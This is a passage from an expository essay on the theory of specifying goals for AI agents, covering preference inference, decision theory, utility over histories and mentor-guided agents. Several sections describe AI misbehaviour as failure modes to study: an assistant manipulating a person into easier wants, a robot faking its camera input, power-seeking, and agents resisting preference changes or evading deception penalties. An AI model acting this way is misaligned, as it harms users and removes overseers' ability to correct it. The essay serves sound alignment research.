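The goal may also not specify how to weigh early results against late ones. Genewein and colleagues note that there is no unique way to do this for tasks without a fixed end, so the designer has to choose a discount. They add that one could consider only environments that resemble our world, but this would require strong extra assumptions.

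If the agent meets predictors, the designer must also choose how it reasons about them. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent that wants to get rich takes one box, while a causal agent with the same goal takes both. Even without a predictor, it can be unclear what would happen if the agent took a particular action. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that may take either a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill. If it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the \$5, the probability of taking the \$10 is zero, so calculating the expected value of that action means dividing by zero.

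A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible but doesn't ensure a sensible result. Another agent in *Embedded Agency* almost always turns left. It believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would probably do harmful things too. It therefore expects turning right to go badly and keeps turning left.

### A planner and a reward

Designers also have to decide what goal to give the system. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, is to try to infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this inference requires assumptions beyond the observed behaviour.

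They explain a person's policy $\pi$ by two things that nobody can observe directly. The reward function $R$ describes what the person wants. The planner $p$ turns any reward function into a policy, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function can fit the person's policy $\pi$, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

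Suppose the person smokes every day. The first three explanations below would fit any policy at all:

| Explanation | Reward function | How the person chooses | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the highest reward | Help the person smoke |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the lowest reward | Get the person to do anything else |
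| Indifferent planner | 0 for everything | Does the same whatever the reward | Anything |
| Ordinary account | Good health matters most | Plans ahead but gives in to cravings | Help the person quit |

All four make the same predictions, but a helper that picked the wrong one could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which shows that for any policy the helper follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible. In a single choice between two actions, with rewards between −1 and 1, the maximum regret is 2. A helper that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 if one action is worth 1 and the other −1, and no helper can guarantee less.

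### Why simplicity does not identify the true explanation

Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem here, although preferring simple functions breaks the tie in the original no-free-lunch theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the three degenerate explanations are among the simplest that fit, as measured by the Kolmogorov complexity of the planner and reward together.

Suppose the simplest explanation of any kind takes a million bits. A program containing it can compute the person's policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines, such as "give a reward of 1 to the action this policy takes", then turn the policy into one of the degenerate explanations. If those lines take 100 bits, the degenerate explanation takes at most 1,000,100 bits.

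The ordinary account also has to specify which actions are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes much more information. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to specify its size for each product and person. People also disagree about what is rational. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, some participants changed their minds about the rational choice after hearing an argument.

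If the ordinary account is 1,000 bits longer than a degenerate one, a universal prior gives it $2^{-1000}$ times the weight, and no observation of behaviour can change that ratio. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the ordinary account is more complex, but they haven't proved it, partly because nobody has formally defined a reasonable account.

The other result doesn't depend on this conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the true explanation and have the planner reverse the signs again before it plans, the behaviour stays the same, and the new explanation is only slightly longer or shorter. A helper that gives equal weight to $R$ and $-R$ expects every plan to be worth exactly 0, so it has no basis for choosing between plans. A 10-bit difference in length would favour the shorter explanation by 1,024 to 1, but the theorem doesn't establish which of the two is shorter.

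Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to the problem of choosing a reference machine. The result is false in a language that encodes the true explanation as a single "0". They exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs.

Taking running time into account doesn't help much either. To compare rewards, the perfect maximiser must run the person's policy once for every possible action, unless it can read the reward function's code. In that case, it can recognise this special form and run the policy just once.

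### Evidence that goes beyond behaviour

People judge what others want all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

Asking people what they want does not by itself reveal what they want, because a statement is also an action. The perfect minimiser in the table would say "I want to quit" exactly as often as the real smoker does. The statement is evidence for the ordinary account only if we assume that people usually mean what they say.

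Another source of evidence is the process that produces the behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a poker hand that beats anything Bob could hold except a pair of tens, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and think, judging by the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, judging by his confidence, that he has the tens.

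If Alice were a program, we could settle the question by reading her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Reading the code works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning actually represents that chance, and a human brain has no such labels.

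A machine that can influence people has a further opportunity to go wrong. Suppose the best an assistant can achieve for a person's apparent goal is 0.5. It could instead manipulate the person into wanting something easy, which it could satisfy completely for a value of 1. It thinks there is a 1% chance that this is what the person wanted all along. If manipulation would reduce the value for the original goal only to 0.499, it has an expected value of

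$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.499 \approx 0.504$$

and the assistant prefers it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the general form of this calculation, and warn that less rational people give the assistant more to gain by overriding them.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

Recent work generally assumes a planner and studies what an observer can recover, or how much harm a small error does. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who watches somebody still discovering their own tastes, such as a viewer trying out film genres. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average regret shrinks to zero, it can do well by guessing that the viewer's latest choice is the best one. But no method can always recover the rewards, because two viewers may both settle on thrillers even though one finds comedies nearly as good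 and the other hates them.

The observer can learn more by making a stronger assumption. Suppose the viewer chooses each genre with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the genre's reward and $\beta$ measures how reliably the viewer picks better options. A viewer who picks thrillers 80% of the time and comedies 20% then values thrillers more by $\ln(4)/\beta$, or about 1.39 if $\beta = 1$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that $\beta$ isn't negative. If $\beta$ were −1, the same choices would mean that the viewer values comedies more by 1.39. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, $\beta$ belongs to the planner, and its sign is a normative assumption.

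Some errors are fairly harmless. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an observer who misjudges how consistently an expert chooses gets every reward wrong by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of options unchanged. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) reports that a wrong assumption about someone's initial uncertainty causes errors that are largest early on and generally fade as observations accumulate. Assuming the wrong choice rule causes errors even when the observer knows the exact probability of each choice.

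Errors can also greatly increase the amount of data needed for learning. Researchers often model a person's choice between two answers with the Bradley-Terry rule, in which the odds depend only on the difference between the answers' scores. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that when pairs are chosen at random, any departure from this rule makes the number of comparisons needed for $n$ answers eventually grow like $n^2$ instead of $n \log n$. For 500 answers, these expressions are 250,000 and about 3,100, though the actual number of comparisons also depends on other factors. Choosing the pairs more carefully can avoid the increase if the size of the departure is known.

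An error in a learned reward does more damage once a system optimises for that reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) divides a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. If raters slightly prefer a confident tone, for example, a system that searches hard for the highest-rated answer may find one that is very confident and wrong.

### Goals other than reward

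Even if someone manages to specify a goal, ordinary AIXI can pursue it only as a stream of rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to utility functions that assign a value to the whole history of actions and observations. They mention an argument that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense no matter what rewards they gave it, and suggest that a utility function chosen by the user may be better for alignment.

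An optimal policy may not exist if the utility function isn't continuous. Continuity means that a long enough initial part of a history nearly determines the history's utility. Suppose an agent gets a single reward of $1 - 1/t$ if it first presses a button at step $t$. Pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step always earns slightly more, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

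Wyeth and Hutter also have to deal with programs in AIXI's prior that stop producing observations. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance. Stopping could mean that the agent dies, or only that the program doesn't specify what comes next.

The choice can reverse the agent's decision. Suppose action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has a 1/2 chance each time of stopping the program before it pays. The discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If stopping means death, always taking action 2 is worth only

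$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \times 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

If stopping means ignorance, a cautious agent can assume the lowest possible reward from then on, which is 1 in this example. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it. Wyeth and Hutter calculate the values of 1 and 2/3 and note that the cautious value exceeds 2/3. The value 4/3 follows from their definition.

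They know of no strong argument for the death interpretation, but they concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. So someone has to choose how to treat missing predictions, in addition to choosing a utility function and a prior. Their framework includes ordinary discounted rewards as a special case, so dogmatic priors are still possible.

A utility function over observations also has a problem that Soares and Fallenstein raised about Legg and Hutter's score. They expect high-scoring agents to take control of what they observe instead of changing the world as intended. The orchard robot could maximise the number of healthy trees in its camera image by putting a photograph of healthy trees in front of the lens. Avoiding this requires a goal that refers to the trees themselves, and the robot has to find them in whatever model of the world it has learned. Soares and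 Fallenstein consider this an open problem even for a goal as concrete as making diamond, because a definition in terms of atoms may not match the physics in the agent's model.

### Good performance on a stated class of problems

A designer can name a class of problems and ask for good performance on it, instead of looking for the best agent for U in general. Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make this possible when an agent must learn as it acts. The designer can assume that the agent can recover from every error, that it knows enough beforehand to avoid disaster, or that somebody will help it. In the orchard, the first assumption might mean considering only fungi that a second treatment can remove.

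This gives the designer a precise claim to prove or test. But the claim doesn't cover problems outside the class, so somebody has to judge whether the real orchard is inside it. Even a small class can be hard. The two doors form a class of only two environments, and no policy is best in both.

### Doing as well as a trusted overseer

A designer can also ask an agent to do about as well as a mentor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents its proposal as an answer to earlier results that AIXI may explore too little and that agents that explore enough must eventually try everything.

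Their agent maximises expected reward under a universal prior that allows for rewards as low as $-L$, though true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it expects them to continue unless it does something new. Suppose $L = 99$ and the agent expects 0.7 per step from its usual behaviour. It will try a new plan that would otherwise give 1 per step only if it thinks the risk of getting −99 forever is below 0.3%.

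If the agent's best plan looks worse than a fixed threshold, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from the results. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. They also prove that its own planning won't cause a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused it. For example, if no mentor has ever released a fungus, and a short program can recognise such a release, the agent won't release one on its own initiative.

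This protects against a badly specified goal as well as against traps, because the agent can't pursue the goal into situations that its mentors would never enter. But the agent can miss a good plan that no mentor would try, and the mentors have to be safe. The guarantees assume that the agent's prior includes the true environment, and the agent is incomputable.

The agent may also be slow to become independent of its mentors. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the theorem's schedule, mentors still choose about 70% of actions around step one million, falling to about 4% around step one trillion.

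### Leaving the decision theory open to revision

Since any decision theory does worse than some rival in some apparently fair problem, a designer may prefer not to commit an agent to one permanently. People could then correct the agent's theory as they discovered its faults.

Soares and Fallenstein explain that, by default, an agent has a reason to resist changes to its preferences, because a changed agent would do less to satisfy the present ones. Making the agent uncertain about its values doesn't remove the problem, since it may still resist changes to the way it handles that uncertainty. If designers penalise deception, the agent has an incentive to find methods that their definition doesn't cover. Soares and Fallenstein want an agent that reasons as if it were incomplete and possibly flawed, but they say that how to build one is an open problem.

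Letting the agent revise its own decision theory raises another difficulty, because the agent needs a standard for judging revisions. An agent that uses causal decision theory has a reason to become a one-boxer before a predictor examines it but not afterwards, so the theory it starts with affects which theory it adopts.

A fixed rule for revising decision theories is also a decision procedure, so it seems possible to build a problem on which the rule does badly. This is an inference from Skalse's argument about decision theories in general, and it resembles Sterkenburg's reply to Putnam about how scientists propose hypotheses. If people revise the decision theory without following a fixed rule, the argument doesn't apply directly, but there is also no theorem about how the agent will eventually behave.

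### Written rules of conduct

Rules of conduct can set a target without defining an optimum. In September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft code that puts human control first and is meant to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). People without mathematical training can read and criticise such a code, and nobody has to write down a prior or a complete utility function to use it. But a model still has to interpret words like "control", and rules that forbid some actions don't determine which of the remaining ones is best. The connection between such codes and the theorems is an inference. A rule against irreversible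 actions would stop the orchard robot from releasing the fungus whichever reference machine it used, but in the world where the fungus is protective, the rule would cause 40% of the trees to die.
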